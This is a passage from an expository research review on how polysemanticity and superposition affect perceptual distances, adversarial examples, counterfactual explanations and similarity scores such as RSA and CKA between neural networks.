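Zhang and colleagues did not measure polysemanticity, so their results do not show whether a network whose features were less mixed would have scored higher. They show only that a distance computed on mixed features can work well for this kind of comparison.

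### What came after LPIPS

Several later distances build on LPIPS or compete with it. *E-LPIPS* (2019) combines LPIPS distances over random transformations of the images for robustness. *Seeing Eye to AI?* (2025) lists two other distances based on deep features, PieAPP and DISTS. *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) adapts its comparison of structure and texture to each part of the image. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (Severo, Theis and Ballé, 2023) proposes a distance that needs no neural network or training. To the extent that this distance works, matching human judgments of low-level similarity does not require learned concepts, mixed or otherwise.

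*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) still uses Zhang and colleagues' data to test low-level similarity. Collections for testing higher-level similarity include NIGHTS, which contains choices between artificially generated images, and THINGS. According to *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026), THINGS contains 4.7 million choices of the odd one out among three objects, drawn from a set of 1,854. Comparing a distance with these choices comes much closer to testing whether it confuses cats with cars.

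### A car with the activations of a dog

Distances over deep features can fail badly on images made to defeat them. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) adjusted the pixels of a source image to bring its activation vector as close as possible to that of an unrelated guide image. They limited how much any colour value could change, typically to 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. In one example, an altered photograph of a car still looked like the same car to a person, but its activations in a late layer were almost identical to those of a photograph of a dog.

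The effect held across 100 random pairs. The network never put an altered image in its source's class, and it put 95 per cent of them in their guide's class. In a similar test, 71 per cent of the altered images had the same three nearest neighbours as their guides. This makes altered images hard to detect by looking for unusual activation vectors.

The researchers then repeated the search on versions of the network with random weights. The next table shows the final distance to the guide as a fraction of the original distance, in a late layer with 4,096 neurons. "Orthonormal" weights are random weights adjusted to form vectors of equal length at right angles to each other.

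| Largest change to a colour value | Trained network | Random orthonormal weights | Ordinary random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The search worked about as well on an untrained network with orthonormal weights as on the trained one. Sabour and colleagues suggest the cause may lie in the structure of deep networks. Neurons in a random network also respond to arbitrary mixtures of patterns, so the experiment does not rule out mixing as a contributing cause. But the search can succeed even when training has not packed several concepts into one neuron.

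Replacing the layer's neurons with monosemantic units would not fix the distance, because the error happens in earlier layers. A sparse autoencoder receives only the layer's activation vector. If the car and the dog have almost the same vector, they activate the same units, except for a few that are close to their thresholds.

A network with cleaner features throughout might be harder to fool. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer some indirect support in *Beyond Interpretability*. They trained simple classifiers on the features of image networks after replacing 90 per cent of the training labels with random ones. Accuracy on a set of 100 classes was 34.4 per cent with ordinary features, 45.9 per cent with sparse-autoencoder units, and 48.1 per cent with features from a network trained to be more monosemantic. Monosemantic features also coped better with random noise in the images. But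 random errors are much easier to withstand than a deliberate search for inputs that fool the network, and the study measured accuracy, not distance.

Sabour's results are compatible with the success of LPIPS because the two tests use different kinds of images. The LPIPS tests used blur, noise and software errors that occur in practice. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) points out that the noise in adversarial images is very unlikely to occur in natural ones. A distance that is reliable for ordinary comparisons can therefore become unreliable once an optimiser searches for its weaknesses.

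### Matching activations in an unrecognisable image

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, found a different kind of failure. They started with random noise and adjusted it until its activations in a chosen layer matched those of a natural photograph, without requiring the result to look like anything. They call these images model metamers, after the term for physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart.

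People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They often recognised the object when the match was in an early layer, but when it was in one of the last layers, their accuracy fell almost to chance (about 6 per cent) and many of the images looked like noise. The networks still assigned these images to the right class. The pattern was the same in all ten standard image networks tested, so a distance near zero in a late layer does not guarantee that two images look alike or even show the same kind of object.

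Superposition could produce such matches, just as it makes the car and dog look like a faint clock. An image that starts as noise might weakly activate many features in a combination that no photograph produces, and restricted isometry does not guarantee that distances are preserved in that case. Feather and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Monosemantic neurons would not prevent metamers, however. If the last layer had one monosemantic neuron for each of 1,000 classes, every picture that activated the beagle neuron at 1 and the others at 0 would have the same vector, whether it showed a beagle or a patch of noise that triggered the neuron. The information that distinguishes the two pictures is lost before the last layer, so renaming or separating that layer's features cannot recover it.

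People recognised metamers more often when they came from networks trained to resist adversarial examples, though still less often than they recognised natural photographs. Training networks to rely less on texture made no difference, and networks trained without labels had much the same problem as those trained with labels.

Among 25 networks trained to resist adversarial examples, the more resistant ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers (correlation 0.31, p = 0.099). Vulnerability to adversarial examples and unrecognisable metamers may therefore have partly different causes, which counts against blaming polysemanticity for both.

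Feather and colleagues also found that people were better at recognising a network's metamers when other networks recognised them too. Each network thus seems to be insensitive to some differences that people and other networks respond to. Accidental mixing of features would vary between networks this way, but so would many other results of training.

Polysemanticity therefore explains only some bad distances well. It can explain why two natural images of unrelated things are too close when they activate the same neurons, and why L1 distance changes with the choice of axes. It may also contribute to metamers and to Sabour's altered images, but this is untested, and both could occur without it.

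### Comparing inputs by sparse-autoencoder units

If mixed neurons make some distances misleading, comparing inputs by more interpretable units might bring distances closer to human judgement. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with words. For each word, they recorded which units of a sparse autoencoder were active, ignoring how strongly. They measured the similarity of two words as the number of units active for both, divided by the number active for either. If "robin" activates 40 units, "hawk" activates 50, and they share 30, their similarity is 30 ÷ 60 = 0.5.

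The human data came from classic psychology experiments on categories such as birds. People in these experiments also judged how typical each member was of its category, with a robin being a more typical bird than a penguin. The researchers grouped words by similarity and checked whether the groups matched the human categories. They also checked whether more typical members were more similar to the category's name.

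The autoencoder units did no better than the model's ordinary activation vectors on either test. Both methods recovered the broad categories to some extent, but in many settings the best grouping from units was worse than the best from the model's initial word vectors. Similarity based on units had almost no correlation with human ratings of typicality and was more closely related to the cosine similarity between the model's activation vectors.

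This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that interpretable units automatically give human-like distances, since the pattern was similar in models with 270 million to 27 billion weights. But the method ignores how strongly each unit is active, and it treats two different units as unrelated even if their directions are similar. For example, an autoencoder may have separate units for songbirds and birds of prey. Counting shared units then misses the relationship between them, which the original activation vectors can preserve through G. A distance that also used the units' strengths and directions might do better.

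The experiment also does not show how well the approach would work for images. *Binary Sparse Codes* (2026) describes a related way to score lists of active units, which subtracts the average overlap between inputs of different classes from the average overlap within a class. This score tests whether a distance separates categories, but it does not measure how similar people find two members of the same category. The odd-one-out choices in THINGS would test that more directly.

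Bolik and colleagues looked for a reason by adding adjectives to nouns. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" should leave the units for "shovel" active and activate others for the colour. Artificial data with known features gave roughly this result when the autoencoder was large enough. In real language models, adding one or more adjectives usually deactivated between 20 and 60 per cent of the units that were active on the noun alone.

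Such losses greatly affect distances. Suppose "shovel" activates 50 units and "yellow" adds 20. If all 50 "shovel" units remain active, the similarity between "shovel" and "yellow shovel" is 50 ÷ 70 = 0.71. If 20 of the "shovel" units become inactive, the similarity falls to 30 ÷ 70 = 0.43, although the object is the same.

Absorption, in which a specific unit takes over from a general one, could cause some of the losses. But Matryoshka autoencoders, designed partly to reduce absorption, showed a similar pattern. Bolik and colleagues also doubt that interference between overlapping directions could explain so many losses. In the middle layers, about 60 per cent of the lost units had been active at an earlier layer, so the model may have used some of their information before it disappeared from the layer where the researchers measured the distance.

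## Counterfactual explanations measured on high-level features

When a computer system refuses someone a loan, a useful explanation is the smallest change that would have led to approval. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) call this a counterfactual explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a bank rejects an applicant who earns £30,000 a year but would have accepted her on £45,000. The explanation can help her understand the decision, contest it or get a better result next time, without needing to know how the system works.

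A counterfactual explanation depends on a distance measure, because the "smallest change" is undefined until someone decides how to compare, say, a rise in income with one fewer debt. It also has to name what changes. Both tasks are fairly easy for a loan form. For image networks, researchers have proposed using high-level features to measure the distance and name the changes, so polysemantic features could undermine both.

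### One search for explanations and attacks

The same search can produce a counterfactual explanation or an adversarial example. As Freiesleben writes it in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, the search looks for the input x′ that minimises

d(x, x′) + λ d′(f(x′), y)

Here x is the original input, f is the model and y is the desired output. The distance d measures how much the input has changed, d′ measures how far the model's output is from y, and λ sets the balance between them. Wachter and colleagues increase λ step by step until the output is close enough to the target.

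In Freiesleben's loan example, the search might find that an applicant needs a salary €5,000 higher and one fewer outstanding loan. His image example is a network that reads handwritten digits for a postal service. For a picture of a 6, a helpful result would be a similar picture that lacks the lower-left stroke and that the network reads as a 5. For a picture of a 0, the search might instead leave the digit intact but add stray dots that make the network read it as a 5. The second result is an adversarial example, and a fraudster could use it to misdirect parcels.

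Wachter and colleagues recommend an L1 distance that adjusts for how much each variable usually varies:

d(x, x′) = sum over all variables k of |x_k − x′_k| ÷ MAD_k

MAD_k is the median absolute deviation, the typical gap between a value of variable k and the middle value in the data. Dividing by it makes a change of £1,000 count for less where incomes vary widely. The distance uses L1 because minimizing it tends to change only a few variables, which keeps the explanation short.

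The choice of distance can change the explanation. Wachter and colleagues found this with a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. One student had a grade average of 3.7, an exam score of 48 and an above-average prediction. They searched for the closest hypothetical student with an average prediction. With plain Euclidean distance, the hypothetical student had an exam score of 45.9 and an impossible grade average of −1.6. When they scaled each variable by its spread, the exam score was 33.1 and the grade average was 3.5. The first result suggests that the real student's prediction was above average because of earlier grades, and the second suggests that it was because of the exam.

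### What separates an explanation from an attack

Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name" and gave two reasons why it usually explains nothing. The usual distance measures favour tiny changes to many pixels over a clear change to a few. The altered images also seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they do not describe a situation that could have occurred.

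Browne and Swift reject both reasons in *Semantics and explanation*. They note that researchers have fooled networks by changing a single pixel, which is a sparse and visible change but doesn't explain the decision. Other researchers fooled networks with photographs of printed adversarial images, taken with cheap cameras, so these images can occur in the real world. Browne and Swift conclude that counterfactual explanations differ from adversarial examples in what the changed quantities mean. An applicant knows what income is and why a bank might care about it, but the redness of one pixel doesn't help anyone understand why a network called a picture a building.

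Freiesleben replies that quantities with clear meanings can also produce adversarial examples. Suppose a bank's model has learned that people with more pets tend to repay their loans. An applicant who claims two more pets than she has may get the loan, although her ability to repay hasn't changed. Freiesleben therefore proposes a different test, under which an input counts as an adversarial example only if the model misclassifies it, whereas the model may classify a counterfactual correctly. A model that read every digit correctly would have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals, such as the 9 that most resembles a given 3.

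He adds a second, less important difference. A counterfactual has to be the closest input with the desired outcome, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough for the attack to work. Suppose the closest successful applicant has a higher income, and a slightly more distant one has the same higher income and is also male instead of female. If the bank presents the second as the explanation, gender appears to have affected the decision when it did not.

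Freiesleben also explains why the search tends to produce adversarial examples for images but not for loan forms. Even a small picture of a digit has 784 pixels, and the training pictures cover a tiny part of the space of possible pictures. Pictures of different digits are usually far apart, so the nearest input with a different output is probably unlike anything in training, and the network is unreliable on such inputs. A loan form has few variables, and a search using the usual distance measures changes only one or two of them, so the result is more likely to be realistic.

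Freiesleben's test works well as a definition, but applying it requires knowing the correct answer for the altered input, and that answer may be unknown. He acknowledges this problem and suggests that a causal model could help by identifying changes, like the extra pets, that should not affect the decision. Browne and Swift's practical point still holds under his test, since a counterfactual that the model classifies correctly can be useless to someone who cannot describe the change.

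### A hubcap neuron with a second meaning

Browne and Swift suggest describing changes to a network's hidden neurons instead of its pixels. In their invented example, a network labels an image "building" while neuron 41435, which generally activates for hubcaps, has an activation of 0.32. If the activation had been 0.87, the label would have been "car". They say such explanations would be possible if researchers could interpret hidden neurons, but cite the neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars as a sign that this problem is far from solved.

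Suppose neuron 41435 also activates for curtains. The explanation then becomes that the network chose "building" because a neuron for hubcaps and curtains had an activation of 0.32, and that it would have chosen "car" if the activation had been 0.87. The next table shows what a reader can infer in each case.

| What the reader wants to know | Neuron for hubcaps | Neuron for hubcaps and curtains |
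|---|---|---|
| What produced the 0.32? | Something slightly like a hubcap | Perhaps a curtain in a window of the building |
| What should change in the picture? | Add a clear hubcap | Add a hubcap, or perhaps more curtains |
| Is this a sensible reason to choose "car"? | Yes | Only if hubcaps are the cause |
| How large is a change of 0.55? | About as large as adding a hubcap | It depends on which of the two changes |

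The explanation is still true of the network. If this activation rises to 0.87 and all the others stay the same, the later layers will choose "car", whatever caused the rise. But adding curtains to the photograph would also activate other neurons, such as one for windows, and these could cancel the effect. The explanation therefore gives the reader little guidance about how changing the picture would change the network's choice.

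A loan form that combined income and number of pets into one score could cause the same confusion. An applicant who needed a higher score would not know whether to increase their income or get more pets.

A neuron with one meaning avoids the ambiguity of a polysemantic neuron, but changing it alone may still give an activation vector that no photograph produces. For example, a photograph with a hubcap normally also shows a tyre and part of a car, which activate other neurons, and raising only the hubcap neuron leaves those unchanged. Wachter and colleagues' requirement that a counterfactual describe a possible situation therefore also applies to activations inside the network.

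### Two doubts about a distance on late features

Freiesleben considers using late features to improve the distance measure. The search would compare activations just before the final classifying layer instead of pixels. He finds this promising but gives two reasons for scepticism.

His first reason is polysemanticity. Citing Olah and colleagues, he points out that very different inputs can activate the same high-level feature, so a distance over such features may also lack a conceptual justification. For example, replacing a curtain with a hubcap might not change the activation of neuron 41435.

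His second reason is that adversarial images look almost identical to the originals. A distance that matches human judgement should therefore be small between them, and the search will still find the adversarial images. To exclude them, the distance would have to be large between two pictures that people can hardly tell apart.

The geometry of the last layer supports the second doubt. In many image networks, this layer computes the score for each class as a weighted sum of the activations before it. Suppose "building" leads "car" by a certain gap. To close this gap, the activation vector has to move from y to some y′ with

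|y′ − y| ≥ gap ÷ |w_car − w_building|

where w_car and w_building are the lists of weights for the two classes. If the gap is 1 and the lists differ by a vector of length 5, a move of 0.2 in the right direction is enough. A photograph with an actual car would change many other activations as well, so it would usually be much further away.

The closest result by this distance is therefore any image that moves the activation vector just far enough, whether or not it shows a car. Sabour and colleagues moved activation vectors much further than that with barely visible pixel changes, so an adversarial image could probably produce the smaller move. Giving every neuron a single clear meaning would not prevent this, so the second doubt is stronger than the first.

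### Whether a distance needs features with names

Even if these features have no clear meaning, it does not follow from that alone that a distance over them may be unjustified, so the first doubt needs further argument. In Freiesleben's own glossary, a distance is conceptually unjustified if it treats inputs as close when they are not similar in any meaningful sense. By this definition, the coordinates don't need names as long as the distance puts meaningfully similar inputs close together.

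His example shows that a distance measure can mislead even when the features have clear names, such as "income" and "pets". A simple distance might place a person with no pets and an income of €10,000 close to someone with the same income and 22 pets, although the second person is highly unrealistic, since 22 pets would probably cost too much on that income.

Names are not necessary either, since a rotation can make every neuron polysemantic without changing any Euclidean distance.

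But a rotation does change L1 distances, so it can change which explanation the search finds. Suppose either of two changes would switch a network's answer from "building" to "car". One raises the hubcap feature by 1.2, and the other raises the hubcap and headlight features by 0.8 each. The next table compares the sizes of these changes when each feature has its own neuron and when the features are rotated by 45 degrees.

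| Change | L1, own neurons | L1, rotated | Euclidean, both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubcaps by 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.70 | 1.2 |
| Hubcaps and headlights by 0.8 each | 1.6 | 1.13 | 1.13 |

A search with the L1 distance finds the hubcap change when each feature has its own neuron. After the rotation, it finds the combined change, which now involves only one neuron and so looks like the simpler explanation, even though it alters two things in the picture. Euclidean distance selects the combined change in both cases.

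Freiesleben's first doubt is therefore justified for the kind of distance Wachter and colleagues recommend. It can also apply to Euclidean distance when features are in superposition. But polysemantic neurons alone do not make a distance unjustified. Clear meanings matter much more for wording an explanation than for measuring distance.

### Penalising changes inside the network

Freiesleben left open the empirical question of whether a better distance would reduce the number of adversarial examples. Elliott, Law and Russell tested a closely related idea in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2021). They note that the smallest edit that stops a network from recognising a bird should ideally alter the bird, but in practice the changes are scattered over the image.

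One possible reason is that a tiny change to the pixels can grow as it passes through the layers. Elliott and colleagues therefore penalise changes to the activations inside the network as well as to the pixels:

loss = (M(x′) − T)² + λ′ × sum over chosen layers l of |C_l(x′) − C_l(x)|² + λ |x′ − x|²

M is the margin by which the original class's score exceeds the next highest score, and T is a negative target for M, so another class must score higher than the original. C_l is the list of activations in layer l. Most of the tests set T to −2 and gave the penalty on activations 10,000 times the weight of the penalty on pixels.

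They then checked whether the changed pixels lay on the object. In the localisation test, they drew a box around the largest changed region and counted an error if it did not match the object's true box well enough. In the pointing test, they checked whether the point of greatest change, after some blurring, fell on the object. In the deletion test, they greyed out the most changed pixels first, and a low score means the network's confidence in the original class fell quickly.

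| Test | Without the penalty on activations | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation error | 46% | 43% |
| Pointing, all images | 81.2% | 85.1% |
| Pointing, small objects with distractions | 62.9% | 69.0% |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.07 |

All four results improved modestly. The penalty uses squared Euclidean distance over the network's existing neurons, which nobody had to name or separate. This is good evidence that a distance can be useful without interpretable coordinates.

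The best layers depended on the test. In a trial of the localisation test on 1,000 images, a penalty on a group of middle layers gave an error of 42.5 per cent, while a penalty on only the deepest layer tried gave 57.4 per cent. In the pointing test, a single late layer worked best. These results give mixed support for measuring distance just before the classifying layer.

The changes also remained invisible to people, consistent with Freiesleben's second doubt. Elliott and colleagues think this is because many slight pixel changes can still add up to a new class, even when the penalty stops them from growing through the layers. They turn the changes into a map of the regions the network is sensitive to. A person can see from the map that the changes are on the bird, but not how the bird would have to differ.

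### Searching among images a generator can make

Another approach restricts the search to realistic images. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, use a generative model, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into an image G(z). They first find the list that best reproduces the original image. They then adjust it in small steps to raise the classifier's score for the desired class:

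z ← z + η × (rate at which f(G(z)) changes with z)

The step size is η, and the search stops when the score f reaches its target. It starts from the original image and changes it gradually, so the result tends to resemble the original even though the search does not minimise a distance.

This method produces changes that people can see. In one example, a classifier mistook a handwritten 6 for a 0 and gave "6" a probability of 0.15. After 1,000 search steps, the stroke at the top left had grown longer and the probability was 0.70. However, reproducing the picture with the generator had raised the probability to 0.27 before the search began, so more than a fifth of the total increase came from differences between the original and its copy.

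Goldwasser and Hooker also tested the method on CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities with labels for 40 attributes, such as glasses and lipstick. They trained a simple predictor for each of a selection of attributes and scored how much it changed:

score for attribute a = g_a(x′) − g_a(x)

g_a is the predicted probability that the attribute is present. For instance, when a classifier judged a woman to be young, the counterfactual showed her with whiter hair and less makeup, and the scores for dark hair and heavy makeup fell.

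The words in these explanations come from the CelebA labels, so the method does not need to name the classifier's own neurons. But it can only describe changes that have a label. In one counterfactual for a classifier of perceived gender, the person's hair became much shorter, and no score reflected this because the labels do not include hair length.

The scores also show what changed, but not which changes affected the classifier. Lipstick and heavy makeup often occur together, so the generator may change both even if the classifier responds to only one. This problem, which Freiesleben's gender example illustrates, can arise here because the search may not find the closest counterfactual.

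Goldwasser and Hooker present their evidence mainly as example images, and they did not compare the method with a wide range of alternatives. They also acknowledge that the method works poorly when the generator cannot reproduce the original image well. Within these limits, the examples show that a search can produce readable counterfactuals for images. But restricting the search to realistic images also hides any patterns the classifier relies on that people cannot see, and some researchers think such patterns cause adversarial examples.

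### Where adversarial examples come from

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that images contain patterns that predict the right class, even though people do not notice them and tiny pixel changes can reverse them. They call these patterns non-robust features. Training only for accuracy rewards a network for using them. Freiesleben similarly thinks that adversarial examples arise partly because networks have not learned the robust concepts that people use.

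The main evidence comes from training on images with the wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues altered images so that a network misclassified them, then labelled each image with the class the network had wrongly chosen. A picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained on these pictures nevertheless classified ordinary images well, so the invisible changes must have contained real information about cats. In a related experiment, ordinary training on images that contained only robust features produced networks that were fairly resistant to attack. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) accepts these results as a starting point but questions whether non-robust features are really useful.

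In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that interference between features that share neurons may be the main cause of adversarial examples. Suppose the direction for "car" has an inner product of 0.05 with each of 1,600 other feature directions. Raising one of those features by 0.01 adds only 0.0005 to the reading for "car", which a threshold easily removes. Raising all 1,600 by the same amount adds 0.8. Ordinary images rarely produce this coordinated change, but an attacker can search for one that does, and can exploit the same kind of interference at every layer.

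They tested this in networks like those of Elhage and colleagues, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks on features of different rarity, which controls how much superposition develops, and attacked each with input changes a tenth as large as an average input. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, but vulnerability temporarily fell when features shared dimensions in opposite pairs.

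Superposition also decreased when Gorton and Lewis trained the networks to resist attacks. In one comparison, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference between features as the resistant one. But resistant networks were often harder to fool than expected from their amount of superposition, so the arrangement of the feature directions probably matters too.

The evidence from real networks is less direct, because nobody can yet control superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on versions of the image classifier ResNet-18 that differed in their resistance to attack. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more resistant versions more accurately with the same number of active units. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition and say they can think of no other explanation. But the activations of resistant networks may instead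 vary mainly along fewer directions, which would make them easier to rebuild however much the features overlap. Korznikov and colleagues also found that an autoencoder can rebuild activations well while missing most of the features, which is another reason for caution.

Adversarial images also activated more autoencoder units than ordinary ones. In the last group of layers, an attack that took many small steps increased the average number of active units from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack increased it only to 128. The larger increase is consistent with interference, but an image unlike anything in training might activate many units for other reasons.

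The two accounts could both be right, because a network could store non-robust features in superposition. Ilyas and colleagues describe what information the altered pixels contain, while Gorton and Lewis describe how a network stores its features. Gorton and Lewis also interpret the experiment with wrong labels differently. They suggest that the altered pixels trigger interfering combinations of useful features, so a new network can still learn from them.

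Neither account has enough evidence to be the whole explanation. Sabour and colleagues could also manipulate the activations of untrained networks, which had learned no features from data, robust or otherwise. That experiment matched activations and did not test classification, so it is only suggestive. Elhage and colleagues found a link between superposition and vulnerability to attack in their small networks, but hesitated to say how much it explains in practice. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also connects the two. A decisive test would reduce superposition in a large network without training it to resist attacks, then measure whether it became harder to fool.

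The answer affects how much counterfactual explanations could gain from better features. If non-robust features are the main cause, a network could have a separate neuron for every feature and still rely on patterns that people cannot see or name. If superposition is the main cause, polysemantic neurons and adversarial examples are largely the same problem, and reducing the overlap between features would make networks both easier to explain and more robust. Gorton and Lewis expect a tradeoff, because a network of the same size could then represent fewer features.

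## Comparing two networks that hold the same features

Two networks trained separately on the same photographs may learn the same features but store them along different directions. Researchers who compare such networks, or compare a network with a brain, usually calculate a similarity score from the raw activations. If the networks store their features in superposition, this score can be low even when the features are identical.

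### Three similarity scores

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. Researchers record a network's activation vector for each image in a set and make a table of how different the vectors are for every pair of images. They make a second table for the other network, or for a brain region, and calculate the correlation between the two tables. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* used 96 images, which form 4,560 pairs, and measured difference as 1 minus the correlation between two activation vectors.

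The tables have a row for each image, not each neuron, so researchers don't have to match neurons across the two networks. *Representational geometry* describes this as the method's great convenience, because matching them is difficult and usually takes a separate set of data.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centered kernel alignment, or CKA, for comparing networks. It starts by subtracting each neuron's average activation. The table then contains the inner product of the activation vectors for every pair of images, including each image with itself. If K and L are the tables for the two networks, the score is the cosine similarity between them:

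CKA = sum over all i and j of K_ij L_ij ÷ √(sum of K_ij² × sum of L_ij²)

The third score, R², comes from linear regression, which predicts each neuron in the second network from a weighted sum of the neurons in the first. R² is the share of the second network's variance that these predictions explain. If the first network has at least as many neurons as there are images, regression can usually fit any set of responses perfectly, so researchers need to test the predictions on new images.

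Kornblith and colleagues tested similarity scores on ten copies of a small image network, each trained from a different random start. For every layer in one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another. They found the corresponding layer 99.3 per cent of the time with CKA and 45.4 per cent of the time with regression.

Rotating a layer changes none of these three scores, apart from the version of RSA that uses correlations between activation vectors. A rotation preserves distances and inner products, and regression can undo it. Polysemantic neurons that result only from rotation therefore have little effect on the scores, but the same is not true of superposition.

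### Two pentagons with a similarity of zero

In the pentagon example, a network stores five features in two neurons as directions 72 degrees apart, in the order car, clock, dog, bread, boat. Suppose a second network stores the same features in the order car, dog, boat, clock, bread. Both networks can identify any of the five objects when the object appears alone. The next table compares a photograph of a car with other photographs that each show one object.

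| Compared with the car | Inner product, first network | Inner product, second network | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clock | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.25 |
| Dog | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.25 |
| Bread | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.25 |
| Boat | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.25 |

The products add up to zero for this object and for each of the others, so CKA is 0. Regression also explains none of the variance. RSA approaches 0 if there are many photographs of each object. By all three measures, the networks appear to have nothing in common, although they store exactly the same features.

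### A score that depends on the compression

Liu and colleagues worked out how general this effect is. In their setup, two networks receive the same underlying features, and each compresses them with its own table of directions. The inner products between images therefore depend on each network's Gram matrix, G.

CKA multiplies the matching inner products from the two networks and adds up the results. Liu and colleagues assume that the features are uncorrelated and have an average of zero and equal variance. With many images, the average product then tends to

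Tr(G_a G_b) = sum over all features p and q of (G_a)_pq (G_b)_pq

The same step for the denominator gives

score ≈ Tr(G_a G_b) ÷ √(Tr(G_a²) × Tr(G_b²))

This is the cosine similarity between the two Gram matrices. RSA tends to the same value because the table entries average zero, which makes their correlation a cosine similarity. The score therefore depends on the angles and lengths of the directions that store the features, so two networks that share every feature won't necessarily score high.

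Liu and colleagues predict the score for two compressions whose entries are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with a variance of 1. For m neurons and n features, the expected numerator is m²n and the expected denominator is mn(m + n + 1). The score is then about m/(m + n + 1), or roughly m/n when there are far fewer neurons than features. For regression, the first network's neurons cover m of the n dimensions of the feature space, so on average they explain m/n of the second network's variance. The next table gives these predictions for two networks that share all of their 1,000 features.

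| Neurons in each network | RSA and CKA | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

In the last row, there are as many neurons as features, yet RSA and CKA reach only 0.50. Both scores are sensitive to the angles between feature directions, and random directions are not at right angles even when there are enough neurons for them to be. Regression can correct for these angles.

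Liu and colleagues ran simulations with 1,000 features, varying the number of active features from 2 to 64 and averaging over 200 pairs of random compressions for each setting. The results matched the formulas closely. With two active features, compressed sensing suggests that recovering them takes on the order of 12 neurons, though the true number may be a few times larger. Even with five times that estimate, the predicted RSA and CKA score is only about 0.06. Two networks can therefore score close to zero even if exactly the same features could be recovered from both.

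### Sharing fewer features and scoring higher

The effect of compression can also reverse a ranking. Suppose each network has l features, and the two networks have m_a and m_b neurons. For random compressions, Liu and colleagues' formulas give approximately

score ≈ share of features in common × √(m_a ÷ (m_a + l + 1)) × √(m_b ÷ (m_b + l + 1))

A wider second network can therefore make up for fewer shared features. The next table uses one of the paper's settings, in which each network has 1,000 features and the first has 449 neurons.

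| Features in common | Neurons in the second network | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 449 | 0.31 |
| 700 | 449 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 150 | 0.20 |

The network that shares 700 features scores slightly higher than the narrower one that shares all 1,000. At these widths, the wider network scores higher whenever it shares more than about 65 per cent of the features. Liu and colleagues found this reversal in simulations at every sparsity level they tried, from 5 to 20 per cent of features active.

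This matters when researchers rank networks of different sizes by their similarity to a brain, because a wide network could rank highest without sharing the most features with it. It could also explain why Kornblith and colleagues found that wider networks are more similar to each other by CKA. Wider layers need less compression, so the score could rise even if the features stayed the same. But wider networks may also learn more similar features, and the score alone can't distinguish between the two explanations. Liu and colleagues note that Gröger and colleagues (2026) have questioned the robustness of the trend with size for scores that compare whole layers.

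### Recovering the features before comparing them

If compression lowers the score, recovering the features before comparing the networks should raise it. Liu and colleagues tested this with networks that learned to compress 1,024 known features and rebuild them with a TopK step. Either 32 or 64 features were active at a time. Training rewarded accurate recovery of the features but not similarity between networks.

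Networks trained from different random starts learned different compressions. Regression between their raw neurons gave lower scores when the networks had fewer neurons, much as in the random case. The researchers then recovered the features from one network and used them to predict the other network's neurons. This score stayed near 1 until there were too few neurons to recover the features accurately. They argue that a lower score is correct below that point, because two networks really do differ if one can separate features that the other cannot.

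Liu and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on only the neurons' activations, without the true features. These autoencoders had 1,024 units, with the correct number active, and recovered only part of the lost similarity.

The test on real networks used CLIP and DINO, an image network trained without labels. Liu and colleagues compared 630 pairs of layers in both directions, training on 40,000 images and testing on 10,000. Each autoencoder had twice as many units as its layer had neurons, with 64 active at a time. Predictions from these units generally correlated more strongly with the other layer's activations than predictions from raw neurons did. Liu and colleagues also claim this result for language models in their abstract, but the experiments they describe use only image networks.

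The result is weaker evidence for superposition than it seems, because the two autoencoders in each pair were trained together. The units for one layer had to reconstruct the activations of both layers, so they learned to predict the other layer directly. Their TopK step also allowed for relationships that a regression on raw neurons cannot capture. Both advantages could raise the score even if neither layer were in superposition. Training each autoencoder separately would be a fairer test.

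### Matching neurons one to one

In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) did train the autoencoders separately. They focused on a stricter score called soft matching, which pairs the neurons of two networks so that the average correlation within pairs is as high as possible. If the networks differ in size, a neuron can be divided among several partners. Unlike the other scores, soft matching can fall when one network is a rotated copy of the other.

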